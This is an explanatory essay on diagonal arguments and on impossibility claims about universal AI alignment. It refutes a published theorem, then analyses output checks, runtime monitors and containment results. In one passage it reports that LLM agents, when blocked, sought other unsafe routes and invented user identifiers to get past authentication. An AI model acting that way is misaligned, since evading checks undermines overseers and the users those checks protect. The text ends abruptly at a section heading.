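# Diagonal arguments against a universal AI alignment method

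## Policies, alignment techniques and the diagonal method

A diagonal argument is a method of proof that starts from a list and builds an object that differs from every entry on it. Georg Cantor published the best-known version in 1891 to show that some infinite collections are too large for anyone to number their members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alan Turing adapted it in 1936 to show that no computer program can answer certain questions about all programs. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) applies the method to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend and without causing harm. Yao argues that no alignment technique is universal, because for any countable set of techniques, some AI behaviour exists that none of them makes safe. Assessing this claim requires some vocabulary and a few older theorems, most of them from computability theory, the study of what programs can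 compute.

### A toy setting

A policy is a rule or program that maps each input to an output. For a chatbot, the inputs are prompts and the outputs are replies. In the toy setting, the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the only outputs are 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). Yao uses the same two outputs as an example.

The policy space is the set of policies that an argument allows. It might contain every function from inputs to outputs, every program, or every setting of one neural network, and a theorem that holds for one of these can fail for another. A harm function is a rule that marks each output as harmful or not. In Yao's version, it assigns zero to harmless outputs and a positive number to harmful ones. Harm therefore depends only on the output. A safe policy gives no harmful output on any input, so one harmful output makes a policy unsafe, however rare the input that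 produces it.

Among functions that give an output on every input, only the one that always outputs 0 is safe. Infinitely many programs compute this function. For example, one program can print 0 at once, while another counts to a million first. A program can also run forever on some input and give no output. By the definition above, such a program does no harm on that input, so a program that never finishes on any input is safe, though useless. A policy is total if it finishes and gives an output on every input.

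An alignment technique is a procedure that takes a policy π and returns a changed policy A(π), which is meant to be safe. One example is extra training that teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests. In the toy setting, one crude technique replaces every policy with the program that always outputs 0. This always succeeds, but it destroys whatever the policy was good for. Another technique changes only the outputs on inputs 1 to 100, setting them to 0, so it works only if all the harmful outputs occur on those inputs. A policy defeats a technique when the changed policy is still unsafe.

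A certifier reads a policy without changing it and may declare it safe. A sound certifier never declares an unsafe policy safe, and a complete certifier declares every safe policy safe. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a certifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, defines a "universal alignment verifier" as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to a chosen set of acceptable behaviours. For the toy harm function, such a verifier is a sound and complete certifier that always finishes with a yes or a no.

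### Cantor's table

Take four policies and write down their outputs on the first four inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Policy 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Policy 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| Flipped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal, in bold, is 0, 1, 0, 0. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives 1, 0, 1, 1. This new row differs from policy 1 on input 1, from policy 2 on input 2, and so on. It differs from policy 4 only on input 4, but a single difference is enough to make it a different policy.

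With four rows this is no great discovery. Four inputs allow sixteen different rows, so any list of four misses at least twelve. The power of the construction is that it works just as well on an endless list. Given policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, define a new policy d by

d(k) = 1 − πₖ(k).

For every k, d differs from πₖ on input k, so d is not on the list. Therefore no numbered list contains every function from the inputs to {0, 1}. A collection is countable if its members fit on such a list, so the collection of these functions is uncountable.

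The proof shows only that d differs from every policy on the list. d is not always worse than those policies. On input 2, for example, policy 2 gives a harmful 1 and d gives a harmless 0. Applications to alignment list techniques or checkers instead of policies, and a diagonal policy goes against the k-th one on the k-th group of inputs. A proof must also show that going against a technique in this way defeats it.

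### Turing and the halting problem

Suppose the rows are the outputs of programs. Programs are finite texts, so they can all be put on a numbered list. Flipping the diagonal seems to be a recipe that a program could follow, but that program would be missing from the list of all programs. Turing (1936) set out this puzzle in *On Computable Numbers*. He called the flipped diagonal β and located the fallacy "in the assumption that β is computable".

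The list is hard to draw up because Turing's machines are supposed to print 0s and 1s forever, but some get stuck and print only finitely many. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits. Suppose that some general procedure could recognise the circle-free machines. Another machine could then go through all machines in order, keep the circle-free ones as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and print the opposite of the n-th digit of pₙ for each n. That machine would itself be circle-free, so it would appear on its own list, say as p_K, and its K-th digit would have to be the opposite of itself. So no such procedure exists. Turing thus adapted Cantor's step, which showed that a collection is too big to list, to show that no machine can answer a certain question in general.

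Turing thought this proof sound but worried that readers would feel "there must be something wrong", so he gave a second proof in which the machine copies the diagonal without flipping it. When the machine reaches its own number on the list, it has to work out the next digit by running itself to find that same digit. It runs forever without producing the digit, so it is not circle-free, which contradicts the assumption.

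Textbooks usually present the result as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the standard proof. Suppose that some procedure always answers this question correctly. We could then write a program q that takes the code of a program p and uses the procedure to find out whether p halts when run on its own code. If p halts, q loops forever, and otherwise q halts at once. Running q on its own code gives a contradiction, because q then halts exactly if it does not. In the table, the rows are programs, the columns are the same programs used as inputs, each cell records whether the run halts, and q reverses the diagonal.

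Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's paper contains neither the name "halting problem" nor this proof. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis used the name in 1958. Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu call this the printing problem and show that it is equivalent to the halting problem. The printing problem is also very close to the question of safety in the toy setting, where a policy is unsafe if it outputs 1 on at least one input.

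### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a general result of this kind, published in 1953. No program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has a given property, as long as the property meets two conditions:

- The property concerns behaviour, meaning the outputs that a program gives (or fails to give) on each input. Two programs that behave alike both have it or both lack it.
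- Some programs have the property and others lack it.

Safety meets both conditions because it depends only on a program's outputs, and the program that always outputs 0 is safe while the program that always outputs 1 is not. Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to alignment this way. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a non-trivial condition on its outputs.

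The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita's example is whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a program can decide by counting. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but a procedure can still be right about particular programs, and even about large families of them. The section on certifying safety covers what this leaves for certifiers. The theorem also does not directly address alignment techniques, which may change a policy without first deciding whether it was safe.

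### The recursion theorem

In the halting proof, q receives its own code as input. Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem makes this unnecessary, because a programmer can write a program as if it already had access to its own finished code and could use that code in any computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives one consequence, which is that there are self-reproducing programs that print their own code whatever the input.

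The theorem has an equivalent form about changing programs. Let f be any computable procedure that turns each program into a program. Then there is a program n such that n and f(n) behave identically on every input, though their code may be quite different.

To prove this, we define a program b(x) for each program x. On input y, b(x) runs x on x's own code, reads the result as a program, and runs that program on y. We can write down b(x) without knowing whether x halts. Now let k be a program that computes f(b(x)) from x, and let n be b(k). On any input, n first runs k on k's own code, which gives f(b(k)), or f(n). It then runs f(n) on the input, so n behaves exactly as f(n) does.

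An alignment technique that works on code and always returns a program is an f of this kind, so it leaves the behaviour of at least one policy unchanged. This need not be a flaw, because the unchanged policy may already be safe. For example, if a technique replaces every policy with the program that always outputs 0, the only policies whose behaviour it leaves unchanged are those that already output 0 on every input.

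### Countable and computably enumerable

The word "countable" in Yao's claim is easy to confuse with "computably enumerable". A set is countable if a numbering of its members exists. It is computably enumerable if some program eventually prints every member and prints nothing else. Every computably enumerable set is countable, but some countable sets are not computably enumerable, such as the set of safe programs in the toy setting.

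The safe programs are countable. If we order all programs by length, and alphabetically within each length, then leave out the unsafe ones, the remaining list has a first program, a second program and so on. The rule for leaving out unsafe programs is clear, but no program can carry it out.

A program can list the unsafe programs. In round n, it runs the first n programs for n steps on each of the first n inputs and prints any program that outputs a 1, so every unsafe program is eventually printed. If another program listed exactly the safe programs, anyone could decide whether a given program is safe by running both listing programs in parallel and waiting for one of them to print it. Rice's theorem rules out such a decision procedure, so no program lists exactly the safe programs. More generally, a program can decide membership in a set exactly when programs can list both the set and everything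 outside it, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Emil Post (1944).

However, Melo and colleagues note that there is an enumerable set of provably aligned systems, which builders can assemble from a finite stock of provably aligned operations. A toy version starts from the program that always outputs 0 and allows combinations such as "run the first program on even inputs and the second on odd inputs". No program on the resulting list ever outputs 1, but the list omits some safe programs, such as one that would output 1 only after finishing a computation that in fact never ends.

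The difference matters in practice for lists of techniques. Techniques in Yao's sense are algorithms, and the set of all algorithms is countable, so a theorem about every countable set of techniques would cover all of them at once. But a policy that has to run the k-th technique needs a way to find it, and the existence of a numbering does not provide one.

### The order of quantifiers

Under Yao's theorem, any countable set of techniques has a single policy that defeats all of them. This implies that every technique in the set is defeated by some policy. The reverse implication doesn't hold, because each technique might be defeated by a different policy.

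Every technique in a family can fail on some policy without any single policy defeating them all. Suppose technique Aₖ sets the output to 0, which is safe, on inputs 1 to k and leaves all other outputs alone. Suppose also that the policy space contains only total policies that give harmful outputs on finitely many inputs. Each Aₖ fails on the policy that outputs 1, which is harmful, on input k + 1 and 0 elsewhere, because Aₖ leaves that policy unchanged. But no policy defeats the whole family. If a policy's last harmful output is on input m, Aₘ removes that output and all earlier harmful ones. A policy that is already safe stays safe under every technique.

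The answer depends on the policy space. If we add the policy that outputs 1 on every input, it alone defeats every Aₖ, because each patch ends at some point and the policy's outputs remain harmful beyond it.

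## The claim that one policy defeats every technique on a list

Yao calls the theorem "No Universal Alignment Technique". Its conclusion is that for any countable set of alignment techniques A₁, A₂, A₃, …, a single policy stays unsafe whichever technique is applied to it. An appendix restates this in symbols: some policy π* in the policy space Π has ε(Aᵢ(π*)) > 0 for every i. Yao measures the alignment error ε by the set of inputs on which a policy gives harmful outputs, so a safe policy has an error of zero. Each technique can be any map from Π to Π.

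Yao's proof does not establish this conclusion. The theorem is false as Yao states it, and a very simple technique is a counterexample.

### Yao's proof, line by line

Yao takes the inputs to be pairs (i, y). The whole number i picks out a technique, and y is any further data, such as the text of a prompt. All inputs that begin with the number k form group k. Yao also picks a policy already known to be safe. Call it s, and let it output 0 on every input. The diagonal policy, which Yao writes as π* and which we can call d, does three things on input (i, y):

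1. It applies technique Aᵢ to the safe policy s, which gives the policy Aᵢ(s).
2. It runs Aᵢ(s) on the input.
3. It outputs 1 if the result was 0, and 0 if the result was 1.

In symbols,

d(i, y) = 1 − Aᵢ(s)(i, y).

Yao runs Aᵢ(s) on y alone, although policies in this proof take pairs as inputs. Running it on the whole pair corrects the slip and changes nothing else.

The construction relies on some unstated assumptions. If d is to be a program, the list must be computably enumerable as well as countable. Each Aᵢ(s) must finish on the inputs in group i, or else d has no output to flip. And d must belong to Π, which Yao defines as the set of policies that a given AI architecture can realise. Yao does not show that such an architecture can run every technique on the list. Even if these assumptions hold, a more serious problem arises when Yao takes an arbitrary technique Aₖ and tries to show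 that Aₖ(d) is unsafe on group k.

Yao begins by saying that d does the opposite of what Aₖ "considers safe" on these inputs. The construction ensures only that d does the opposite of Aₖ(s). A technique only returns a policy, and the harm function alone determines which outputs are safe. If Aₖ turns the safe policy s into one that outputs 1 on group k, then d outputs 0 there and does no harm.

Yao then notes that Aₖ could fix d only by changing its output on every input in group k. This is correct when d outputs 1 throughout the group, but it doesn't prevent Aₖ from fixing d. The purpose of a technique is to change outputs, and Yao's definition doesn't limit how many it may change.

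The definition of d is not circular, though Yao next argues that its dependence on Aₖ creates a "self-referential loop" that no computable technique can resolve. Neither the technique Aₖ nor the policy s depends on d. Together they determine Aₖ(s), which determines d on group k. Aₖ can then be applied to d, but nothing in the earlier steps depends on the result. Turing's machine, by contrast, does encounter itself, because it has to work through a list on which it appears.

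Yao concludes from this supposed loop that Aₖ(d) remains unsafe on group k. The proof fails at this step. Yao constructs d by flipping an output of Aₖ(s), which fixes how d relates to Aₖ(s) but leaves Aₖ(d) open, because the technique may treat s and d quite differently. Cantor's proof avoids this gap because he compares his new row with the same cell that he flipped.

We can see how open it is by putting four techniques at the head of the list, with anything at all after them.

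| k | Technique Aₖ | Aₖ(s) on group k | d on group k | Aₖ(d) on group k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Replace every policy with s | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Flip every output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Replace s with a policy that always outputs 1, and every other policy with s | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every combination of Aₖ(s) and Aₖ(d) occurs, so what a technique does to d can't be inferred from what it does to the safe policy. Technique 4 is perverse because it harms only the policy that was already safe, but it meets Yao's definition.

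The argument does work in one case. Suppose that every technique makes the safe policy harmful throughout its own group, so that Aᵢ(s) outputs 1 on all of group i. Then d outputs 0 everywhere and behaves like s. If the techniques treat policies that behave alike in the same way, Aₖ(d) behaves like Aₖ(s), which is harmful. But the policy that defeats every technique is then just the safe policy, which we could have named without a diagonal construction.

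### The replacing technique

The proof has a gap, and the second row of the table shows that the theorem is also false. Let R be the crude technique described earlier, which replaces every policy with s. For every policy π, R(π) = s, and s has an alignment error of zero. No policy defeats R, so no policy defeats every technique on a list that contains R. The list of all algorithms that turn policies into policies contains R, so the theorem fails even in the case where it would have mattered most.

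R meets all of Yao's conditions. A program can carry it out, since it only has to print the same code each time. It also maps Π to Π as long as s belongs to Π, and Yao's proof requires s to belong to Π because it applies every technique to s.

The theorem holds exactly when Π contains no safe policy, that is, no policy with zero alignment error. If Π contains a safe policy, the replacing technique is a counterexample. If it contains none, every technique has to return an unsafe policy, so every policy defeats every technique. Yao argues separately that safe policies are extremely rare among the settings of a network, but rarity would not make the theorem true, since R needs only one safe policy.

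A fair objection to R is that it makes a chatbot safe by discarding it, which nobody who asks for a universal alignment method has in mind. The theorem allows this because it doesn't require a technique to keep a policy useful. Yao does impose a requirement of this kind in a different theorem, on hidden triggers, where the changed policy's circuit must be almost as large as the original's. But a usefulness requirement would not be enough to rescue the diagonal theorem. An output check runs the policy and replaces only the harmful outputs with a harmless default. It keeps every harmless output of a total policy and still returns a safe policy.

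### When every technique leaves the safe policy safe

Most techniques that anyone would propose have at least one virtue, which is that they do not turn a safe policy into a harmful one. Suppose that every technique on the list is like this. Then Aᵢ(s) outputs 0 on every input, so

d(i, y) = 1 − 0 = 1

for every i and every y. The diagonal policy outputs 1 everywhere. It has no need to run any technique, and it is the same policy for every list of this kind, so it cannot be tailored to the weaknesses of any particular technique.

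The diagonal policy is also about the easiest unsafe policy to catch. For example, a technique T could run a total policy on a single fixed input, say (1, 1), and return s if the output is 1 and the original policy otherwise. T is a poor safety method because it misses any policy that is harmful only on other inputs. But it leaves s unchanged, and it makes the diagonal policy safe, because that policy is harmful on (1, 1). A list that contains only T is thus another counterexample to Yao's construction, even though T is far from universal.

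Allowing only techniques that are not universal would exclude R, but it would not save the theorem. Each remaining technique fails on some policy, but there may be no single policy that defeats them all, as an example with two techniques shows. Let T be as before, and let U do the reverse, returning s if the policy's output on (1, 1) is 0 and returning the policy unchanged otherwise. T fails on a policy whose only harmful output is on (1, 2), and U fails on the policy that always outputs 1. But any total policy outputs either 0 or 1 on (1, 1). T makes it safe if the output is 1, and U makes it safe if the output is 0, so no total policy defeats both.

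The patching techniques discussed earlier had the same feature, but only on a restricted policy space, whereas T and U work on all total policies. Applying T and U one after the other, in either order, amounts to applying R. If T is applied first, it turns the policies that output 1 on (1, 1) into s. U then leaves s unchanged and replaces all the others. Two techniques that each have obvious gaps can therefore combine into one that has none.

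### A policy that runs the techniques on itself

Yao's diagonal policy does the opposite of what Aₖ produces from s, but the conclusion is about what Aₖ produces from the diagonal policy itself. A natural repair is to have the diagonal policy apply Aₖ to itself and do the opposite of the result. This would supply the self-reference that Yao mentions but does not include in the proof.

Kleene's recursion theorem makes such a policy possible because it lets a program use its own code. The theorem also applies to AI agents. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats an agent as a saved model together with the code that runs it. Both are finite strings of symbols, so a single number can encode the whole agent. The paper then uses the recursion theorem to build adversarial agents for its impossibility proofs.

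To build the repaired policy, suppose that a program lists the techniques and that each technique always returns a program. For any program p, let f(p) be the program that does the following on input (k, y). It applies Aₖ to the code of p, runs the resulting policy on (k, y), and outputs 1 minus the result. Writing out f(p) from p is a mechanical matter of inserting one text into another, so f is computable. By the recursion theorem, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). Therefore

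e(k, y) = 1 − Aₖ(e)(k, y)

whenever Aₖ(e) finishes on (k, y). When Aₖ(e) does not finish, neither does e.

This equation supplies the link between e and Aₖ(e) that Yao's proof lacked. To see whether this link is enough, we can try the repaired policy on two simple techniques.

Suppose first that Aₖ is the replacing technique R. Then Aₖ(e) is s, which outputs 0, so e outputs 1 on all of group k. The policy e is unsafe, but R still succeeds, because success depends on the policy a technique returns, and R returns s.

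Now suppose that Aₖ changes nothing. Then Aₖ(e) is e, and the equation becomes e(k, y) = 1 − e(k, y). Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this, so e must never finish on (k, y). To find its output there, e has to run itself on the same input, which requires running itself again, and so on forever. Because e gives no output on group k, it does no harm there. If this technique is the only one on the list, e never finishes on any input and counts as safe. The repaired policy therefore fails to defeat a technique that does nothing, although any unsafe policy would defeat it. Yao's original d, which outputs 1 everywhere for this list, does defeat it.

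One could count a failure to answer as misalignment. The policy e would then defeat the technique that changes nothing, but it still would not defeat R. Alternatively, one could restrict the policy space to total policies, which would exclude e.

The equation itself shows why the repair falls short. Where both policies finish, they give opposite outputs, so there are two possibilities:

- Aₖ(e) outputs 0 and e outputs 1. The technique has removed a harmful output.
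- Aₖ(e) outputs 1 and e outputs 0. The technique has introduced a harmful output.

The repair proves only that the technique changes what the policy does on that input, which is true in both cases. Alignment techniques are meant to change policies, so a change alone does not show that the technique failed. For e to defeat the technique, the second possibility must occur on at least one input, and the equation gives no more reason to expect it than the first.

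Changing how the policy uses Aₖ(e) would not help either. The policy could copy the technique's result instead of flipping it, or use the results of several techniques at once, but R would still return s because its output does not depend on the policy it receives.

The same device does work against checkers. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. One of the paper's main tools is a program that consults the gatekeeper about itself and then does the opposite. For any checker that always answers "safe" or "unsafe", we can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then outputs 1 if the answer is "safe" and 0 if it is "unsafe". If outputting 1 is unsafe and outputting 0 is safe, the checker is wrong about this program whichever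 answer it gives.

A checker gives a verdict on the program it reads, and that program can make the verdict false because it controls its own outputs. A technique returns another program instead of a verdict, and e can affect that program's outputs only if the technique keeps some of e's code or behaviour. The technique that changes nothing keeps all of e, but R keeps none of it, so e cannot affect the outputs of the program R returns.

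### Later versions, the Lean proof and replies

According to Yao's abstract, a formal verification of the paper's core theorems in Lean 4 is in progress. Lean is a proof assistant that accepts a proof only when each step follows from its logical rules. No finished Lean proof of the diagonal theorem seems to have appeared, and none is possible if the formal statement matches the printed one, because a list with R in every position is a counterexample. Someone who knows Lean could formalise that refutation in a few lines. An attempt to formalise Yao's own argument would fail at the step from Aₖ(s) to Aₖ(d), because no rule permits it.

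The gap also affects Yao's suggestion, elsewhere in the paper, to combine the diagonal construction with the theorem on hidden triggers. The combination is meant to make the changed policy both hard to verify and definitely unsafe on particular inputs, but the diagonal construction cannot guarantee that the policy is unsafe on those inputs.

Yao (2025) reaches an even broader conclusion in a follow-up published later that year, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, which argues that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for any useful universal approximator. A universal approximator is a family of networks that can come as close as one likes to any continuous function. Instead of a diagonal argument based on the "discrete, symbolic nature of Turing machines", the follow-up uses the geometry of neural networks. It argues that networks able to represent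 complicated functions must be full of points where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output.

This argument does not restore the diagonal theorem. The replacing technique is not a direct counterexample to the follow-up, because the follow-up is about useful systems and a policy that always outputs 0 is useless. But Yao infers what every useful network in a family must do from what the family can represent, without enough support. A family that can represent unstable functions can also represent very stable ones. For example, setting the weights and biases of a network's last layer to zero makes it output 0 on every input. To rule out stable networks that are also useful, Yao relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Their existence is good evidence that current networks are fragile, but it does not prove that every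 useful network must be.

Sensitivity is also different from harm. A network may switch abruptly between two harmless replies when one word of the prompt changes. The follow-up would count this as a catastrophe in its technical sense, but both replies would score zero on the harm function in *The Alignment Trap*.

No published reply to the diagonal proof seems to exist. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that general guarantees of alignment are out of reach. A theorem against universal techniques might have helped his case, but he cites Yao's *The Alignment Trap* for a different result. It shows that in some settings, checking whether an expressive policy meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete, which means that no known general method is always fast. Yao's abstract also omits the diagonal theorem. The five main results it lists, none of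 which depends on that theorem, concern the rarity of safe policies, the difficulty of verification, the shortage of training data on rare disasters, the amount of information in safety rules, and conflicts between training for capability and training for safety.

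## What a technique that changes policies can guarantee

Unlike the replacing technique, an output check keeps a policy's harmless outputs. The proof of its guarantee is short and relies on some assumptions about harm. A diagonal argument proves a limit on any technique that has to make policies helpful as well as harmless.

### The output check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) describe a check of this kind in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the published version of their undecidability paper. They assume a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects an output, the check returns a dummy output that the judge approves. This works only if the judge approves at least one output for every input.

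In the toy setting, the harm function is the judge and 0 is the default. For any policy π, let C(π) be the policy that does the following on input x:

1. Run π on x and wait for its output y.
2. If y is harmless, output y.
3. If y is harmful, output 0.

Suppose π is total, meaning that it gives some output y on every input. C(π) outputs y if y is harmless and 0 if y is harmful. Either output is harmless, so C(π) is safe. C(π) also agrees with π on every input where π's output is harmless, so if π is already safe, C(π) behaves exactly as π does.

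If the only outputs are 0 and 1, C changes total policies in the same way as the replacing technique, because 0 is the only harmless output. The two differ when there are more outputs. Suppose 2 is a harmless and useful answer, and a policy outputs 2 on even inputs and 1 on odd inputs. The replacing technique turns every output into 0, while C keeps the 2s.

Rice's theorem does not rule out C, because C never has to decide whether a policy is safe. It checks only the policy's output on the input it is given. Melo and colleagues make a similar comparison for neural networks. Proving directly that a network with L-bit inputs is safe would mean testing all 2^L inputs, whereas the check needs only one run of the network and one of the judge per use. Their example is a network that reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat. It might output a number above 1, which is not a valid probability.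 Clipping every output to the range from 0 to 1 prevents this for all pictures, whatever the network has learned.

### Adding a time limit

The proof requires π to be total. If π runs forever on some input, C(π) does too. Running forever counts as harmless under the definition used here, but the user gets no answer. The self-referring policy e from the previous section causes this problem if C is on its list of techniques.

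Real systems may also never halt. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model stops when it produces an end-of-text marker, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers therefore cut the model off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model in a loop can still run forever, even though each call ends, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter to limit the whole run.

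The output check can use a counter in the same way. Let T(x) be any computable time limit for input x, such as a million steps for every input. The policy C_T(π) runs π on x for at most T(x) steps. If π gives a harmless output in that time, C_T(π) repeats it. Otherwise, C_T(π) outputs 0.

C_T makes every program π safe and total, even if π never halts, because C_T(π) runs π only up to a time limit and never outputs anything harmful. It also keeps every harmless output that π produces within the limit. The table below compares the techniques on a policy that is fast and useful on input 1, harmful on input 2, slow but useful on input 3, and gives no output on input 4.

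| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2, in time | 1, in time | 2, after the limit | No output |
| Replacing technique | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output check | 2 | 0 | 2 | No output |
| Timed output check | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can now try to build a diagonal policy against C_T. By the recursion theorem, there is a program d that has access to its own code. On input x, d simulates C_T(d), then outputs 1 if the result is 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps. The simulated check runs a copy of d for up to 1,000 steps. To finish in that time, the copy would have to simulate the check, including another copy's entire run, and then flip the result. Simulating a run takes at least as many steps as the run itself, so d's run would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible. The copy is therefore still running when it reaches the limit,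 and the check outputs 0. After the check returns this result, d outputs 1.

So d is unsafe and contradicts its checked version, but it answers only after C_T(d) has returned the harmless 0. Its answer therefore doesn't affect anyone using C_T(d).

Since C_T never outputs 1, d could skip the simulation and output 1 immediately, but the check would then replace the 1. No other policy can make the check fail either. The check repeats any harmless output that arrives in time, so a policy can differ from its checked version only by being harmful or late, and the check returns the default in both cases.

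For any computable time limit, some total policy runs just past it on every input before giving a useful answer, and C_T turns all of those answers into 0. No program can read each policy and set a limit that is always long enough. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because we could run any program for the time allowed and conclude that it never halts if it had not yet finished. A technique that gets an answer out of every program must therefore lose some useful answers from slow ones.

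### When harm is not computable

The output check assumes that a program can compute whether an output is harmful, that it can do so from that output alone, and that later events cannot make a harmless output harmful.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, drop the assumption that harm is computable. They define a function Harm(R, D), which has to determine whether running program R on data D will harm humans. A control procedure then lets R run only if the answer is no. To show that no program can compute Harm, they take any program T with any input I and write a new program with two steps:

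1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), an explicit operation that harms humans.

Running T cannot affect the outside world, so the new program harms humans if and only if T halts on I. A program that computed Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human, can run any program on any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

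The proof that Harm is undecidable is correct, but it treats harm as a property of a whole run and requires a verdict before the run begins. A check on each operation needs no verdict in advance. In the two-step program, the check would let T run and block HarmHumans() if T finished, so it would never have to predict whether T halts. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) explain in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that monitoring programs enforce undecidable requirements this way, by "waiting until a prohibited event is about to occur".

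Critics of the containment result have mostly objected instead that its proof covers only arbitrary programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers work with particular programs and could build an AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the same point about the proof, though it is pessimistic about confining powerful AI. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that methods for restricted classes of programs would be too limited for a superintelligence that takes the state of the world as its input. Their argument does not apply to the timed output check, which works on arbitrary programs.

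*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems of this type, including uncontainability, and concludes that they "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That conclusion is too broad if it covers techniques that change policies, because the timed check gives a complete guarantee for every program, provided its assumptions about harm hold.

The difficulty lies in those assumptions. HarmHumans() is easy to recognise by its name, but real systems can cause harm in too many ways to list. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty with their check is defining the judge.

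Even a precise definition of harm may not be computable. Suppose that the outputs are programs, as with a coding assistant, and that an output counts as harmful if the program would ever print a 1. Judging an output then means solving the printing problem, which no program can do in general. The check could use a stricter test and pass only programs that come with a computer-checkable proof of safety. It would still guarantee that every output it returns is harmless, but it would no longer keep every harmless output.

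### When harm depends on more than one output

Two actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful in sequence. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file, since it might leak what it read. A check can enforce this rule by recording only whether the program has read a file and blocking all messages once it has.

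Some rules require more memory. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an AI assistant that sends emails and makes payments, with a daily cap on the total it may pay any one recipient. Payments that each look harmless can together exceed the cap, so the check needs a running total for each recipient. This is still simple to compute, and the output check extends to it easily if the judge receives the history of past actions along with the next action.

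A monitor cannot enforce every rule, however much memory it has. Schneider's example is information flow, which concerns what someone can infer about a secret by watching a program. A program that prints "done" whatever the secret is reveals nothing about it, but one that prints "done" only when the secret is a certain number reveals that number by printing it. When the secret is that number, both programs can produce the same record. They differ only in what they would print for other secrets, so a monitor that sees only the actual run cannot tell them apart.

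A separate problem is that an action's harm can depend on what happens later. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back by force. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The announcement is harmful only if the first program then uses the resource again. To judge the announcement when it appears, a check would have to predict whether the program will do this, which is as hard as the halting problem. If the check waits until the program uses the resource again, it can easily detect the violation, but by then two programs are using the resource and the check can't undo that.

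The output check can wait for harm to become visible only if it can still stop the harm at that point. A chatbot's reply might look harmless but give a reader the last piece of information needed for an attack, and no later check can take that information back.

The guarantee also requires that a policy affect the world only through outputs that the check inspects. This is true of a policy by definition, but engineers have to make it true of a real system. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the rule against sending has to cover them all. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor.

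*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for agents built on language models, finds these problems in current systems. It rates runtime monitors as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvements, but they guarantee safety for only one or a few steps. Most systems verify that each action is safe, but none can reliably get from that to a guarantee that the whole task is safe.

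### The cost in usefulness

An output check cannot make a policy more useful. If a policy gives a harmful output on every input, the checked version gives the default on every input. Melo and colleagues list two further drawbacks: the time needed to run the judge and a possible loss of accuracy when the default replaces an answer.

The loss is greater when the judge makes mistakes. For example, another AI model usually decides whether an email contains personal data, and it will sometimes be wrong. Ray distinguishes two kinds of error: false blocks, where the judge stops a harmless action, and misses, where it lets a harmful one through. For each miss rate, the judge's information limits how low the rate of false blocks can go, and no combination or refinement of rules can get below that limit without more information. A judge can always avoid all misses by blocking everything, but Ray considers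 that guarantee empty.

In practice, blocking an action often changes what the agent tries next, but Ray's calculation assumes it does not. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a "verifier tax" in tests of agents with safety enforcement. When enforcement blocked a direct violation, the models found other unsafe routes to the same goal, and they also made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A check that recognised every harmful action would stop these attempts too, but the agent might then spend its time on blocked attempts instead of the task.

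Blocking can also make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores agents on the final state of their task, where some rule-breaking actions silently corrupt that state beyond recovery. Blocking such actions raised both safety and task success. The gain in task success isn't guaranteed, however, because a check's guarantee covers only harm.

### A diagonal limit on repair

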